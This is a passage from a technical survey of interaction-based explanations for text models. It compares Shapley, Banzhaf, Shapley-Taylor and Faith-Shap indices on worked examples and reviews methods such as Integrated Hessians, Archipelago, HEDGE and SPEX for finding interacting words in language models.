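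| Faith-Shap | $(-1)^{k-s}\dfrac{s}{k+s}\dbinom{k}{s}\dfrac{\binom{t-1}{k}}{\binom{t+k-1}{k+s}}$ if $t>k$; otherwise $0$ | Efficiency for all scores; best fit |

The order $k$ appears only in the last two rows, so those two scores change with the order. They become the Möbius coefficients when $k=n$. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices give a pair the same score whether the explanation stops at pairs or also includes triples.

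### Three words that work only together

The differences between the indices are easiest to see in a model that outputs 1 when all three of its words are present and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero Möbius coefficient is 1, for the triple. Explanations of order 2 don't score triples, so each index has to represent the effect with scores for the three pairs and three single words.

If the third word is absent, the first two have no joint effect, since the output is 0 whether or not they are present. If the third word is present, their joint effect is $1-0-0+0=1$. The pair's score is therefore the weight that an index gives to contexts containing the third word. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one unit and adds it and the third word in random order. The third word comes first half the time, so the score is ½. The Banzhaf index gives the two contexts equal weight, so the score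 is also ½. The Shapley-Taylor index adds all three words separately in random order and measures the pair's joint effect in the presence of the words that came before both of its members. The third word comes before both in one third of the orders, so the score is ⅓.

A word makes a difference only if the other two are present. It comes last in one third of all orders, so its Shapley value is ⅓. Both other words are present in one of the four possible contexts, so its Banzhaf score is ¼. The Shapley-Taylor index at order 2 measures a single word's effect only in an empty text, where it has none, so its score is 0.

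| Index at order 2 | Each pair | Each word | Sum of all six scores | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | ½ | ⅓ | 2½ | −6.6 |
| Banzhaf interaction | ½ | ¼ | 2¼ | −4.4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | ⅓ | 0 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Faith-Shap | ½ | −⅙ | 1 | 0.81 |

Only the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores add up to the output of 1. The single-word scores of the Shapley interaction index are Shapley values, so they add up to 1 on their own, and including the pair scores counts the same effect again. The last column gives the surrogate fit with the pair scores included and all eight masked texts weighted equally. The two negative figures are a reason not to add up the scores of those indices in this way, but they are not a fair criticism of the indices, which were not designed for it.

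All four pair scores are based on the pair's expected joint effect when every other word stays in the text with probability $x$, independently of the others. The Banzhaf index sets $x$ to ½. The Shapley interaction index averages the expected effect evenly over all values of $x$ from 0 to 1. The Shapley-Taylor index at order 2 uses the weight $2(1-x)$, which gives more weight to texts with most of the words removed. Faith-Shap uses $6x(1-x)$, which gives more weight to the middle of the range. In the three-word model, the expected joint effect is $x$, so the four scores are ½, ½, ⅓ and ½, respectively.

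The scores differ more when more words must be present for the model to respond. If it responds only to a fixed phrase of ten words, a pair's expected joint effect is $x^8$. The pair's score is then about 0.11 under the Shapley interaction index, 0.05 under Faith-Shap, 0.02 under Shapley-Taylor and 0.004 under Banzhaf.

### Scores as the coefficients of a polynomial

Write $x_i=1$ if word $i$ is in the text and 0 if it is masked. An explanation of order 2 is then a polynomial:

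$$g(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i x_i+\sum_{i<j}\phi_{ij}x_i x_j$$

The product $x_ix_j$ is 1 only when both words are present, so $\phi_{ij}$ counts only then. One can choose the coefficients to bring $g$ as close as possible to the model over all the masked texts, by minimising

$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}\mu(S)\,\bigl(v(S)-g(S)\bigr)^2$$

where $\mu(S)$ says how much an error on the text $S$ matters. This is what Tsai and colleagues mean by "faithful": a matter of surrogate fit, and so narrower than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

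Faith-Shap uses the weights

$$\mu(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

and allows no error at all on the empty and the full text, which is how the scores come to add up. These are the weights that yield the ordinary Shapley values when the polynomial has no pairs. They favour nearly empty and nearly complete texts. In a twenty-word sentence, the 20 texts that keep one word together count about five times as much as the 184,756 texts that keep ten.

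For the three-word model, one can find the best fit by hand. All three words play the same role, so let each word have the score $p$ and each pair the score $q$. The polynomial must match the model's output of 1 on the full text, so $3p+3q=1$. The model outputs 0 for every text with one or two words, whereas the polynomial predicts $p$ for one word and $2p+q$ for two. These six texts all have the same weight, so the best fit minimises $p^2+(2p+q)^2$. Substituting $q=\tfrac13-p$ gives $p^2+(p+\tfrac13)^2$, which is smallest at $p=-\tfrac16$, and then $q=\tfrac12$. The negative score for single words offsets the pair scores, reducing the prediction for texts with two words from ½ to ⅙. It doesn't mean that any word ever lowers the model's output.

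The Banzhaf index comes from the same exercise with equal weights on all masked texts and no exact constraints. Most of the possible masked versions of a long text keep about half of its words, so those dominate the fit. Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman proved the connection in 1992, and *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) extends it to unequal weights. Patel and colleagues use the result to argue that the Banzhaf index is the optimal explanation of a model at a given order. However, the theorem covers only the tuples of maximum size. In the three-word model, the best polynomial under equal weights is

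$$g(x)=\tfrac18-\tfrac14(x_1+x_2+x_3)+\tfrac12(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)$$

Its pair coefficients equal the Banzhaf scores of ½, but its single-word coefficients are −¼ instead of the Banzhaf index's +¼. Tsai and colleagues call the complete set of coefficients the Faith-Banzhaf index. Its error is ⅛ on each of the eight texts, and its $R^2$ of 0.86 is the highest any explanation of order 2 can reach here. This fit requires an inexact prediction of ⅞ for the text it is supposed to explain.

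### Which axioms should a score satisfy?

Dhamdhere and colleagues reject the Shapley interaction index because its scores don't sum to the total effect of the words. They consider a model that adds 1 for each of three words and a further $b$ if all three are present. As one would expect, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each word 1 and divides $b$ among the three pairs. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair $b/2$, so the pairs together get $3b/2$ instead of $b$. No fixed correction would help, because the inflation grows with the number of words. When a model responds only to $n$ words together, the pair scores sum to $n/2$ times the effect.

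They also consider a repair, subtracting half of each pair's score from the Shapley values of its two words. They object that single-word scores can then have the wrong sign, and give $1-b/3$ as the repaired score. This seems to be a mistake, since the correct score is $1-b/6$, but that also turns negative once $b$ is large enough. For texts of three words, the repaired scores are exactly those of Faith-Shap, so the objection also applies to that method, which had not yet been published.

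Tsai and colleagues would defend a negative score for a word that never lowers the output by saying that one shouldn't read a score in isolation, because what matters is how well all the scores together reproduce the model. They criticise the Shapley-Taylor index for judging single words only in an empty text. In their example, eleven people can work on a task. One person alone produces nothing. Larger groups produce 1 unit per member, minus 0.2 for every pair of members, since people don't always cooperate. Groups of two to ten therefore have a positive output, but all eleven together produce nothing. The Shapley-Taylor index gives zero to every person and every pair, as it would if no group ever produced anything. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.19 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the rule.

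Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example that supports the opposite conclusion. Their model outputs 1 only when at least two of three words are present. No word has an effect on its own, so they regard the model as pure interaction. The Shapley-Taylor index at order 2 fits this view, with 0 for each word and ⅓ for each pair. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, which they find unexpected, and gives the triple −2, which they call a "non-intuitive number". But −2 is the triple's Möbius coefficient, and their own index would also give the triple this score at order 3. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0 and each word ⅓. These scores approximate the model better, with an $R^2$ of 0.67 over the eight masked texts, against 0.33 for the Shapley-Taylor scores. But a reader of the Faith-Shap scores would wrongly conclude that one word on its own has an effect.

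Patel and colleagues don't think that scores need to add up to the model's output. They care more about what happens when software splits the same text differently. One program may treat "isn't" as a single unit and another as "is" and "n't". Suppose that a model outputs 1 if "isn't" and "terrible" are both present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of "isn't" is ½. If "isn't" is split in two, each of the three units gets ⅓, so the two parts of "isn't" have ⅔ in total. Their Banzhaf scores are ¼ each, which still add up to ½. This matters in practice because language models' tokens are often pieces of words. A score that satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom can't have both properties, because requiring scores to add up to the output (efficiency) leads to the Shapley value, while requiring a unit's score to equal the total of its two parts (2-efficiency) leads to the Banzhaf value.

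Their other argument is about monotonicity. In a model that outputs $b$ when three words are all present, they think a pair's interaction should grow with $b$. The Shapley-Taylor index at order 3 gives the pair 0 regardless of $b$. (They state the pair's Banzhaf score as $b$, but their formula gives $b/2$.) Faith-Shap at order 2 violates monotonicity more plainly, since each word's score is $-b/6$ and falls as the word's effect grows. A defender of interaction distribution would answer that the pair should get 0 when the explanation has a separate entry for the triple. That seems right for someone who reads the complete list and can see that entry, but less so for someone who looks up a single pair.

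The recursive axiom has fewer defenders. Tsai and colleagues object that it mainly serves to make the answer unique. Fujimoto and colleagues call it "tailor-made", but they keep the two indices it leads to and derive them from a more intuitive condition. Under this condition, words that have no effect until all of them are present behave like one word, so their interaction should equal the value of that word. Any two words in the three-word model form such a group. Merging them leaves a model that needs two units, each worth ½, which is also the pair's score under both indices.

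Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, because different reasonable combinations of axioms each lead to a different index. They recommend choosing by purpose, and suggest an index that puts everything into the largest tuples for finding strong interactions of one particular size. The examples above support this view. The best-fitting polynomial is the natural choice for predicting what the model will do with other masked versions of a text. The Shapley-Taylor score at order 2 or higher directly shows whether a word has any effect alone, while the Faith-Shap score may not.

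### What replaces a masked word

The choice of filler affects every one of these scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues replaced a missing word's embedding with zeros. In a small convolutional network trained on film reviews, they found that the negation in "won't be disappointed" had an interaction of 0.778, as a share of the total change in output. Tsai and colleagues deleted words from the text. For BERT, "Never forgot" got a pair score of 0.818 towards a positive review, although each word scored negative by itself. The two figures can't be meaningfully compared, because they come from different indices, have different units and rely on different ways of removing a word.

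A third option is to replace words with others drawn at random from a collection of texts and average the outputs. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris define interactions this way, scoring a pair by what remains of the output after subtracting its average over the collection and the average effect of each word. The choice of collection can determine whether the same model and sentence show any interaction. Suppose that a model outputs 1 only when two positions in a sentence both hold a negative word, as they do in the text to be explained. With blanks as filler, neither word has an effect alone and the pair scores 1. If the replacements come from texts in which each position holds a negative word half the time, independently of the other, the pair's score falls to ¼. If the two positions in the collection always match, both negative or both not, the score is 0, because finding two negative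 words together is then no more than one would expect.

Filling gaps with words that fit the remaining text avoids some strange inputs. However, *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that the Shapley-Taylor index then no longer guarantees a score of zero for a feature the model doesn't use. Such a word can still influence which words fill the other gaps, and those words can change the output. The guarantee holds if the choice of filler doesn't depend on the remaining words.

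Lundstrom and Razaviyayn interpret the baseline as the state in which a feature is absent, and their uniqueness proof relies on that interpretation. They accept that a model may have no input that represents absence, and think this whole family of methods may be unsuitable in that case. It is doubtful that such an input exists for text. A zero embedding may not correspond to any word the network was trained on, and deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves a valid phrase with the opposite meaning.

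## How can interacting words and phrases be found inside a sentence?

An interaction index can score any tuple of words, but someone has to choose which tuples to score. A twenty-word sentence has 4,845 sets of four words, and a reader can take in perhaps a dozen. Researchers have searched for the important tuples by differentiating the model twice, masking pairs of words, building a tree of phrases, and following the attention between tokens. They use the term "interaction" for the results of all four methods, although the methods don't all measure the same thing.

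### Second derivatives along a path

Integrated gradients scores a word by averaging gradients along a straight line from a blank baseline to the real text. The score changes when the text changes, so it has gradients of its own. *Explaining Explanations* takes advantage of this by applying integrated gradients a second time, to the scores from the first round. The name of the method, Integrated Hessians, refers to the Hessian, a function's table of second derivatives, which measure how one input's effect changes as another input changes. For two different inputs $i$ and $j$ and a baseline $b$, the score is

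$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-b_i)(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(b+\alpha\beta(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

In practice, one computes the second derivatives at several points on the line and adds them up. A word's embedding has hundreds of coordinates, so for text one also sums over the coordinates of both words. The result is a square table with an entry for every ordered pair of words, and the entries sum to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline. Janizek and colleagues call the entry that pairs a word with itself the word's main effect. It equals the word's integrated-gradients score minus its interactions with the other words.

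That name can mislead, because Integrated Hessians gives only half of a product of two inputs to the pair, and a quarter to each word. The invented model of "not bad" is the polynomial $-x_1-2x_2+4x_1x_2$, where each $x$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. Its Möbius coefficients are 4 for the pair, −1 for "not" and −2 for "bad". Integrated Hessians gives the pair a total of 2 (1 for each order of the words), "not" a main effect of 0 and "bad" a main effect of −1. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley-Taylor index of order 2 as an approximation of this integral, but for "not bad" that index gives the Möbius coefficients, so the two can't converge.

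The method would find no interactions in a network built from the ReLU function, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU's graph consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve that approximates it, and don't have to retrain the network. The method also needs fewer points on the line when the curve is smoother.

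The text examples for Integrated Hessians use DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. DistilBERT reached an accuracy of 0.91, compared with 0.82 for a convolutional network. Given "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted a positive verdict with 98.2 per cent confidence, while the convolutional network predicted a negative one with 97.6 per cent confidence. Integrated Hessians showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, but mostly negative interactions in the convolutional network, such as "movie" with "not" and "movie" with "bad". In another sentence, "painfully" counted against the film by itself but had a large positive interaction with "funny".

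In a third example, several negative adjectives about the same film all interact positively with each other. Each further adjective adds less to a verdict that is already negative, and the positive score corrects for this overlap. It doesn't mean that the model treats two insults as praise.

The quantitative test, from 2020, used no text. Janizek and colleagues drew ten independent random inputs, added up twenty functions of two inputs each, such as products or maxima, and trained a three-layer network to predict the sum. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error grew. According to the main text, the error grew fastest with Integrated Hessians for all five kinds of function. According to a caption, an estimate of the Shapley interaction index was an exception, but that estimate was far slower to compute. With 500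 inputs, it would have needed about 1,000 hours to score all pairs in 1,000 samples. Integrated Hessians is slower than its rivals when there are few inputs but becomes faster than them as the number grows, because a graphics processor can compute the second derivatives in parallel. It needs full access to the network's gradients, so it doesn't work on a model that returns only its answers.

Its scores also can't isolate effects of three words. If a model outputs 1 only when three words are all present, each word gets 1/9 and each pair 2/9. The following polynomial contains no three-way effect at all and gets exactly the same scores:

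$$\tfrac49(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)-\tfrac19(x_1+x_2+x_3)$$

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, extend the method by applying integrated gradients three or more times. They trained a model on 500 samples from a formula that included the products of two different triples of inputs, and the third-order scores recovered both triples. They also explained a model of house prices in Taipei, but haven't tried the method on text. Third-order scores still divide the effect of an interaction among several entries. In the three-word model, each of the 27 ordered triples gets 1/27 of the effect, and only six of them contain three different words, so the true triple receives 2/9. The rest goes to entries that repeat a word, which Butler and colleagues concede are hard to interpret. They suggest merging some of them for display.

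Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also use second derivatives, to explain large language models that generate text one token at a time. They score each earlier token individually rather than in pairs, combining second derivatives, the flow of attention and the effect of masking the token. The full Hessian would be far too large to compute, so they estimate what they need from its products with random vectors. They present the second-derivative term as capturing interactions, but the formula as written uses only second derivatives between the coordinates of a single token, and none between two tokens.

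Pramanik and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 paragraphs that each joined a passage of fiction to a passage of science, followed by a question about the science. For a LLaMA model, the method scored 5.10 on a measure of how strongly the attribution concentrates on the relevant passage, and the best rival scored 3.78. However, the measure can't exceed 1 by their definition, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

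### Pairs that merge into groups

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use no derivatives. Their method, Archipelago, needs only the model's outputs for masked texts. It begins by measuring the joint effect of every pair of words in two contexts, with all the other words present and with all of them masked. The strength of the pair is the average of the two squares:

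$$\omega_{ij}=\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(\Delta_{ij}v(N\setminus\{i,j\})\bigr)^2+\bigl(\Delta_{ij}v(\varnothing)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The user decides how many of the strongest pairs to keep. Pairs that share a word then merge, so "not, bad" and "very, bad" become the group "not, very, bad". Groups can grow to any size, and their words needn't be adjacent. Words outside every group stay single. Each group gets the score $v(S)$, the change in output when its words appear alone against a masked background.

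This score measures the group's total effect, not its interaction. "Not bad" gets +1, the effect of the whole phrase, whereas an interaction index would give +4. Tsang and colleagues defend this choice with the example of a review containing both "bad" and "awful". The negative effects of the two words overlap, so their interaction is positive, and a heatmap of interactions would colour them as praise. They argue that interaction strength should determine which words are grouped, and a separate number should show the group's effect. This seems right for a reader who wants to know which phrases influenced the prediction and in which direction.

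The search takes $n^2+n+2$ runs of the model for $n$ words, because it masks each word and each pair in turn, and also keeps each word and each pair while masking the rest. That makes 422 runs for a twenty-word sentence and 10,102 for a hundred-word paragraph. The group scores sum to the model's output, provided that no interaction crosses from one group to another. This condition is hard for a transformer to meet, because if every word interacts at least slightly with some other, merging all the interacting pairs may leave one group that contains the whole sentence. The published sentiment examples keep only the three strongest pairs, so their group scores are not guaranteed to sum to the output.

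The main evidence that Archipelago detects the right interactions comes from simulated functions, because no test on BERT checks its pairs against known interactions. Tsang and colleagues wrote four functions of 40 inputs with known interactions and measured how well each method ranked the interacting pairs above the others. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Archipelago scored 1.0 on all four. The Shapley interaction index scored 1.0 on the function made of simple products, but only 0.50 or 0.51 on the others, which contained rules that apply only when as many as twenty inputs have particular values at once. A random context almost never satisfies such a rule, but Archipelago's two fixed contexts do. Tsang and colleagues chose the functions to suit these contexts, so the test shows that the method works as designed, not that language models contain such rules.

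Archipelago finds interactions among three or more words, because any pair inside the group has a joint effect in one of the contexts. But it doesn't identify the kind of interaction. If a verdict requires all three words, each pair has a joint effect of 1 when the third word is present and 0 when it is masked. If any one of the three is enough, the effects are 0 and −1. After squaring and averaging, every pair has a strength of ½ in both cases, and the merged group scores 1 in both. The explanation therefore doesn't show whether changing the verdict takes one deletion, as in the first case, or three, as in the second.

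Archipelago misses some interactions completely. Suppose that a moderation system ignores the first two insults in a message and adds 1 to its score for each further insult, so a message with four insults scores 2. If all other words are masked, two of the insults have no joint effect, because the system ignores both. If the other two insults are present, each of the pair adds exactly 1, so they don't interact there either. Archipelago therefore finds no groups and gives every word a score of 0. It would detect the interaction only if it tested the pair with exactly one of the other two insults present.

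Tsang and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption, arguing that a blank token has no meaning, so real words are unlikely to form special combinations with blanks. This argument isn't enough, because in the moderation system a simple threshold causes the failure without giving blanks any special meaning. They did test whether a third, random context would change the list of strongest pairs for BERT on SST, and report that the list soon stabilised. This result is reassuring for short film-review sentences, but less so for longer texts with more repetition.

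### Trees of phrases

A scattered group of words can be hard to read, so Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, divide the sentence into phrases. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text, computes the interaction between the two parts for every possible split, and splits the text where the interaction is weakest. It then considers every possible split of either part, again chooses the one with the weakest interaction, and continues until only single words are left.

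The result is a tree, with the whole text at the top and the words at the bottom. A twenty-word sentence takes 19 cuts and produces 38 pieces below the top. HEDGE scores each piece by running the model on it alone. The score is the probability of the class the model predicted for the full text, minus the highest probability of any other class.

HEDGE measures the interaction between two parts with the Shapley interaction index, using phrases in place of words. Computing the index exactly would require masking the other phrases in every combination. HEDGE masks only the neighbouring ones, assuming that a phrase interacts mostly with its neighbours, which keeps the number of model runs polynomial. Like Archipelago, it needs only the model's outputs. Its formula splits the text where the interaction value is lowest, including negative values. Taken literally, this treats a strong negative interaction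 as a weak one, so the tree would separate two words early because they duplicate each other.

Chen and colleagues show trees for a positive review containing "not a bad". BERT classified the review correctly, and its tree isolates "not a bad" at the first step. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, misclassified it, and its tree shows "bad" pushing the prediction towards negative with no effect from "not". Two trees for another review show the same contrast for "never" and "fails".

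Their main experiment, also from 2020, deleted the 20 per cent of words with the highest scores and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell on average. For BERT on SST, it fell by 0.479 with HEDGE, 0.464 with simple removal scores and 0.134 with LIME. On 2,000 longer reviews from IMDB, the figures were 0.411, 0.335 and 0.060. The experiment used only the scores of single words from the bottom of the tree, so it tests the scoring formula but not the phrases.

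In a second test, Chen and colleagues took the words of the highest-scoring phrase and scattered them at random through the rest of the sentence. On SST, this lowered BERT's probability by 0.124, the LSTM's by 0.020 and a convolutional network's by 0.016. When an older tree method, which merges phrases from the bottom up, chose the phrases, scattering them lowered the LSTM's probability by 0.015. BERT's larger drop may mean that it relies on phrases, but scattering words also makes the sentence ungrammatical, and BERT may react more strongly to that.

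Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, object to the rule that grouped words must be adjacent. A transformer's attention can connect words however far apart they are, and some tasks require such connections. In natural language inference, a model reads two texts and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one of their examples, the answer, entailment, depends on "available" in one text and "has a" in the other. A tree that joins only adjacent phrases can't connect these until it joins the whole input. The same problem occurs in sentiment classification, as in their example of a review that praises "the band's courage in the face of" repression and only then adds "is inspiring".

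Their own method, HE, builds its tree from the bottom up. Every word starts as its own group, and at each step the two groups with the strongest interaction merge, wherever their words stand. To measure the interaction, HE takes an existing single-score method and checks how much each group's score changes when the other group is gone:

$$\phi_{ij}=\bigl|A(g_i)-A^{-g_j}(g_i)\bigr|+\bigl|A(g_j)-A^{-g_i}(g_j)\bigr|$$

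Here $A(g_i)$ is the score of group $g_i$, and $A^{-g_j}(g_i)$ is its score without $g_j$. The absolute values fix HEDGE's problem with signs. The tree depends on the chosen scoring method. Ju and colleagues consider this an advantage because scores from different methods mean different things.

With removal scores, both halves of the formula equal the size of the groups' joint effect with the rest of the text in place. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) derive this in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, an earlier version of the work, and conclude that HEDGE's interaction score is a special case of theirs. The derivation leaves out the other contexts that HEDGE averages over, and these can matter. If a review contains three insults, any one of which is enough for a negative verdict, no two of them have a joint effect while the third is present.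 Removal scores therefore give HE no reason to merge any two of them first.

For a twenty-word sentence, this version of HE computes 361 interaction scores. Each score takes about three runs of the model, but storing earlier results avoids roughly half of these runs. With LIME as the scoring method, HE reuses the 2,000 masked texts that LIME has already run through the model. To remove a group, HE refits LIME's linear model on only the masked texts that lack that group.

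In 2023, Ju and colleagues evaluated HE on BERT, using film-review sentences and a natural language inference dataset. They deleted the highest-scoring 10 or 20 per cent of words or replaced them with a filler token. The table gives the average fall in the predicted class's probability across all these settings, in percentage points.

| Method | Without a tree | With HE's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Removal scores | 52.5 | 63.6 |
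| LIME | 62.5 | 68.5 |

HEDGE, which builds its own trees, reached 54.7. LIME does better than that even without a tree, so most of the lead that HE with LIME has over HEDGE comes from LIME itself. LIME had done very badly on BERT in HEDGE's own experiment, which suggests that its settings matter a great deal. The tree adds 6 points for LIME and 11 for removal scores. Ju and colleagues also tried a version of HE that merges only adjacent groups. On both datasets, it did better than using no tree but consistently worse than the unrestricted version, which is direct evidence against the adjacency rule. For the short film-review sentences, even merging groups at random did slightly better than using no tree, so part of the gain there may come from having more groups to choose from.

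Bottom-up merging takes a lot of computation for long texts. *PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) speeds it up by treating the tree as a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the lowest total weight. The weight of a link depends partly on the model's output and partly on the position of the words in a curved geometric space. Two trained matrices map the model's embeddings into this space, one to reflect the categories and the other grammar. The method was twice as fast as one earlier rival and six times as fast as HE with LIME. Deleting the top 20 per cent of words lowered the predicted probability further than with HE and removal scores, by 0.235 on short film reviews and by 0.067 on longer Yelp reviews.

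The method is fast, but it needs access to the model's embeddings and training data for the matrices, and a link may now reflect grammar rather than anything the classifier does with the two words. *PE* also uses the ordinary removal score for its word scores, though it presents them as estimates of Shapley values. It justifies this by saying that attention doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so there is no need to go through all the orders of the words. This confuses the words' positions in the sentence, which stay fixed, with the orders in the Shapley value, which determine which other words are present when a word is added to the text.

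In all of these trees, a word belongs to only one group at any level, so a tree can't represent two separate pairs that overlap. If "not" interacts with both "bad" and "dull", it must merge with one of them first, and the other can then join only that merged pair.

### Following the attention

A transformer's attention weights are an obvious place to look for interactions, but they don't show by themselves what affects the output. Hao and colleagues (2021), as *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* summarises their work, therefore apply integrated gradients to the attention weights in place of the word embeddings. This is self-attention attribution. If $A$ stands for the attention weights in a layer and $A_h$ for those of head $h$, the scores with a baseline of zero attention are

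$$\text{Attr}_h=A_h\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the model's output and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Each head gets a table with a score for every link from one token to another. A link scores high if the head gives it weight and the output depends on that weight. Unlike the pair scores of Integrated Hessians, these scores have a direction.

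A version of BERT with 12 layers of 12 heads has 57,600 such links for a text of twenty tokens. To make them readable, Hao and colleagues keep the most important links in each layer and join them into a tree, which shows how information from the words combines on its way to the output. The scores also identify unimportant heads, which Hao and colleagues could remove from BERT with only a marginal loss of performance. This supports using the scores to judge which heads matter, but it doesn't test whether individual pairs of words interact.

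Computing the scores takes one gradient for each step along the path, which is much less computation than masking every pair, but it requires access to the network's internals. The scores also measure something different from an interaction index. For example, if a classifier has one attention layer that gives each position a fixed weight and adds up the weighted evidence from the words, the words don't interact, but every link to a word with some evidence still gets a nonzero score. In deeper layers, the mixing of context makes these links hard to interpret, as it does single attention weights.

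HETA's attention component deals with some weaknesses of raw attention weights by following only paths that end at the token the model is about to predict, and by accounting for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. Pramanik and colleagues then use the result to scale each token's single score, so the links between tokens don't appear in the explanation.

In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein aim for explanations that connect a phrase in one text to a phrase in another, rather than linking single tokens. Given "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", a person would explain why the sentences contradict each other by pairing "two women" with "two men" and "are running" with "are walking". Their method looks for such pairs in the attention weights.

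The method first chooses one attention head from the top layer, either by inspecting the final classifier's weights or by training a small model to learn how much each head contributes. It then discards the links between tokens in the same text and keeps those between the two texts. The Louvain algorithm, which comes from the study of social networks, sorts the tokens into communities with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Within each community, the method joins neighbouring tokens into spans and pairs every span from one text with every span from the other. It scores each pair by summing the attention weights between its tokens, then outputs a ranked list of pairs.

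This takes little computation, because the attention weights are available after a single run and the Louvain method can handle very large networks. The choice of head is more doubtful, because inspecting the classifier's weights assumes that each segment of the vector entering the classifier belongs to one head. In a standard transformer, the layer mixes the heads' results and processes them further before it produces this vector, so the segments no longer correspond to heads. Because attention weights are never negative, adding them up favours long spans and can't show whether a pair of spans supports the verdict or counts against it. By design, the method also can't detect interactions inside one text, such as "not" with "bad", or combinations of three spans.

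Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on models from the BERT family, using 7,071 examples from natural language inference and fact-checking. When they kept only the three highest-ranked span pairs in each input, the models were significantly more accurate than with baselines that chose one or both spans of each pair at random. When they instead deleted the three pairs, the predicted probability fell much less than when they deleted the baselines' pairs. They conclude that the explanations are often sufficient for the prediction but not always comprehensive, and call the success modest. The deletion result is a serious weakness for a method meant to find the interactions a model depends on. One possible reason is that the inputs repeat the same evidence, so the model can recover from losing the best spans, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the method chose poor spans.

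## Can tuple explanations be computed for large language models?

A text of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and there are $2^{100}$ ways to mask it, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. Running a model on every masked version would take 40 trillion years at a billion runs per second. Sampling doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a polynomial with a coefficient for every word, pair and triple has 166,750 coefficients, and ordinary regression needs at least that many masked texts to determine them.

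Methods that handle longer texts assume that only a few interactions matter (sparsity) and that each involves only a few words. If that is true, the main difficulty is finding the right tuples. A 100-word text has about 79 million tuples of up to five words. Specifying which 100 of these matter takes only about 2,100 bits, so a few thousand well-chosen runs of the model might be enough to find them.

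Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into an algorithm called SPEX. Like Archipelago and HEDGE, it needs only the model's outputs for masked texts, so it also works on models available only through a paid service.

### The Fourier representation

SPEX doesn't search for large Möbius coefficients, the pure joint effects of tuples. It writes the masking function as a sum of different pieces:

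$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

The number $F(T)$ is the Fourier coefficient of the tuple $T$. The formula adds it if the masked text keeps an even number of the tuple's words and subtracts it if the number is odd. To find a coefficient, one averages the outputs with the same signs:

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}v(S)$$

For the invented model of "not bad", the coefficients are −½ for the empty set, −½ for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1 for the pair. The full text keeps the one word in each single-word set and both words of the pair, so its output is $-\tfrac12+\tfrac12-0+1=1$, the correct value.

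These numbers are hard to interpret directly, but they convert into the scores that people use. Kang and colleagues list the formulas, including those for the Möbius coefficient, the Banzhaf interaction index and the Shapley value:

$$a(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T),\qquad I_{\text{B}}(S)=(-2)^{|S|}F(S),\qquad \phi_i=-2\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ |T|\text{ odd}}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

For "not bad", they give the familiar Möbius coefficients of −1, −2 and 4, and Shapley values of 1 and 0. Dropping the Fourier terms for tuples larger than a given order and converting the rest gives the best-fitting polynomial of that order under equal weights.

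The detour reduces the effect of noise, the many small irregularities in a model's outputs that no short explanation can cover. The Möbius coefficient of a five-word tuple adds and subtracts 32 outputs. If each has an independent error of typical size $\varepsilon$, the result has an error of about $5.7\varepsilon$. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so with 1,000 masked texts the same irregularities contribute only about $0.03\varepsilon$. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on sparse Möbius coefficients failed in practice because it amplified noise. Converting Fourier coefficients into Möbius coefficients also multiplies errors, by 32 for a tuple of five. It therefore helps to find the large Fourier terms and discard the small ones before converting.

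Fourier terms are also orthogonal, so they don't overlap in what they explain. Each term's share of the variation in the outputs is its squared coefficient divided by the sum of all the squared coefficients except the empty set's. In "not bad", the pair accounts for 80 per cent and "not" for 20 per cent, so an explanation that scores only single words can't have a surrogate fit above 0.2 on this model when all four masked texts count equally.

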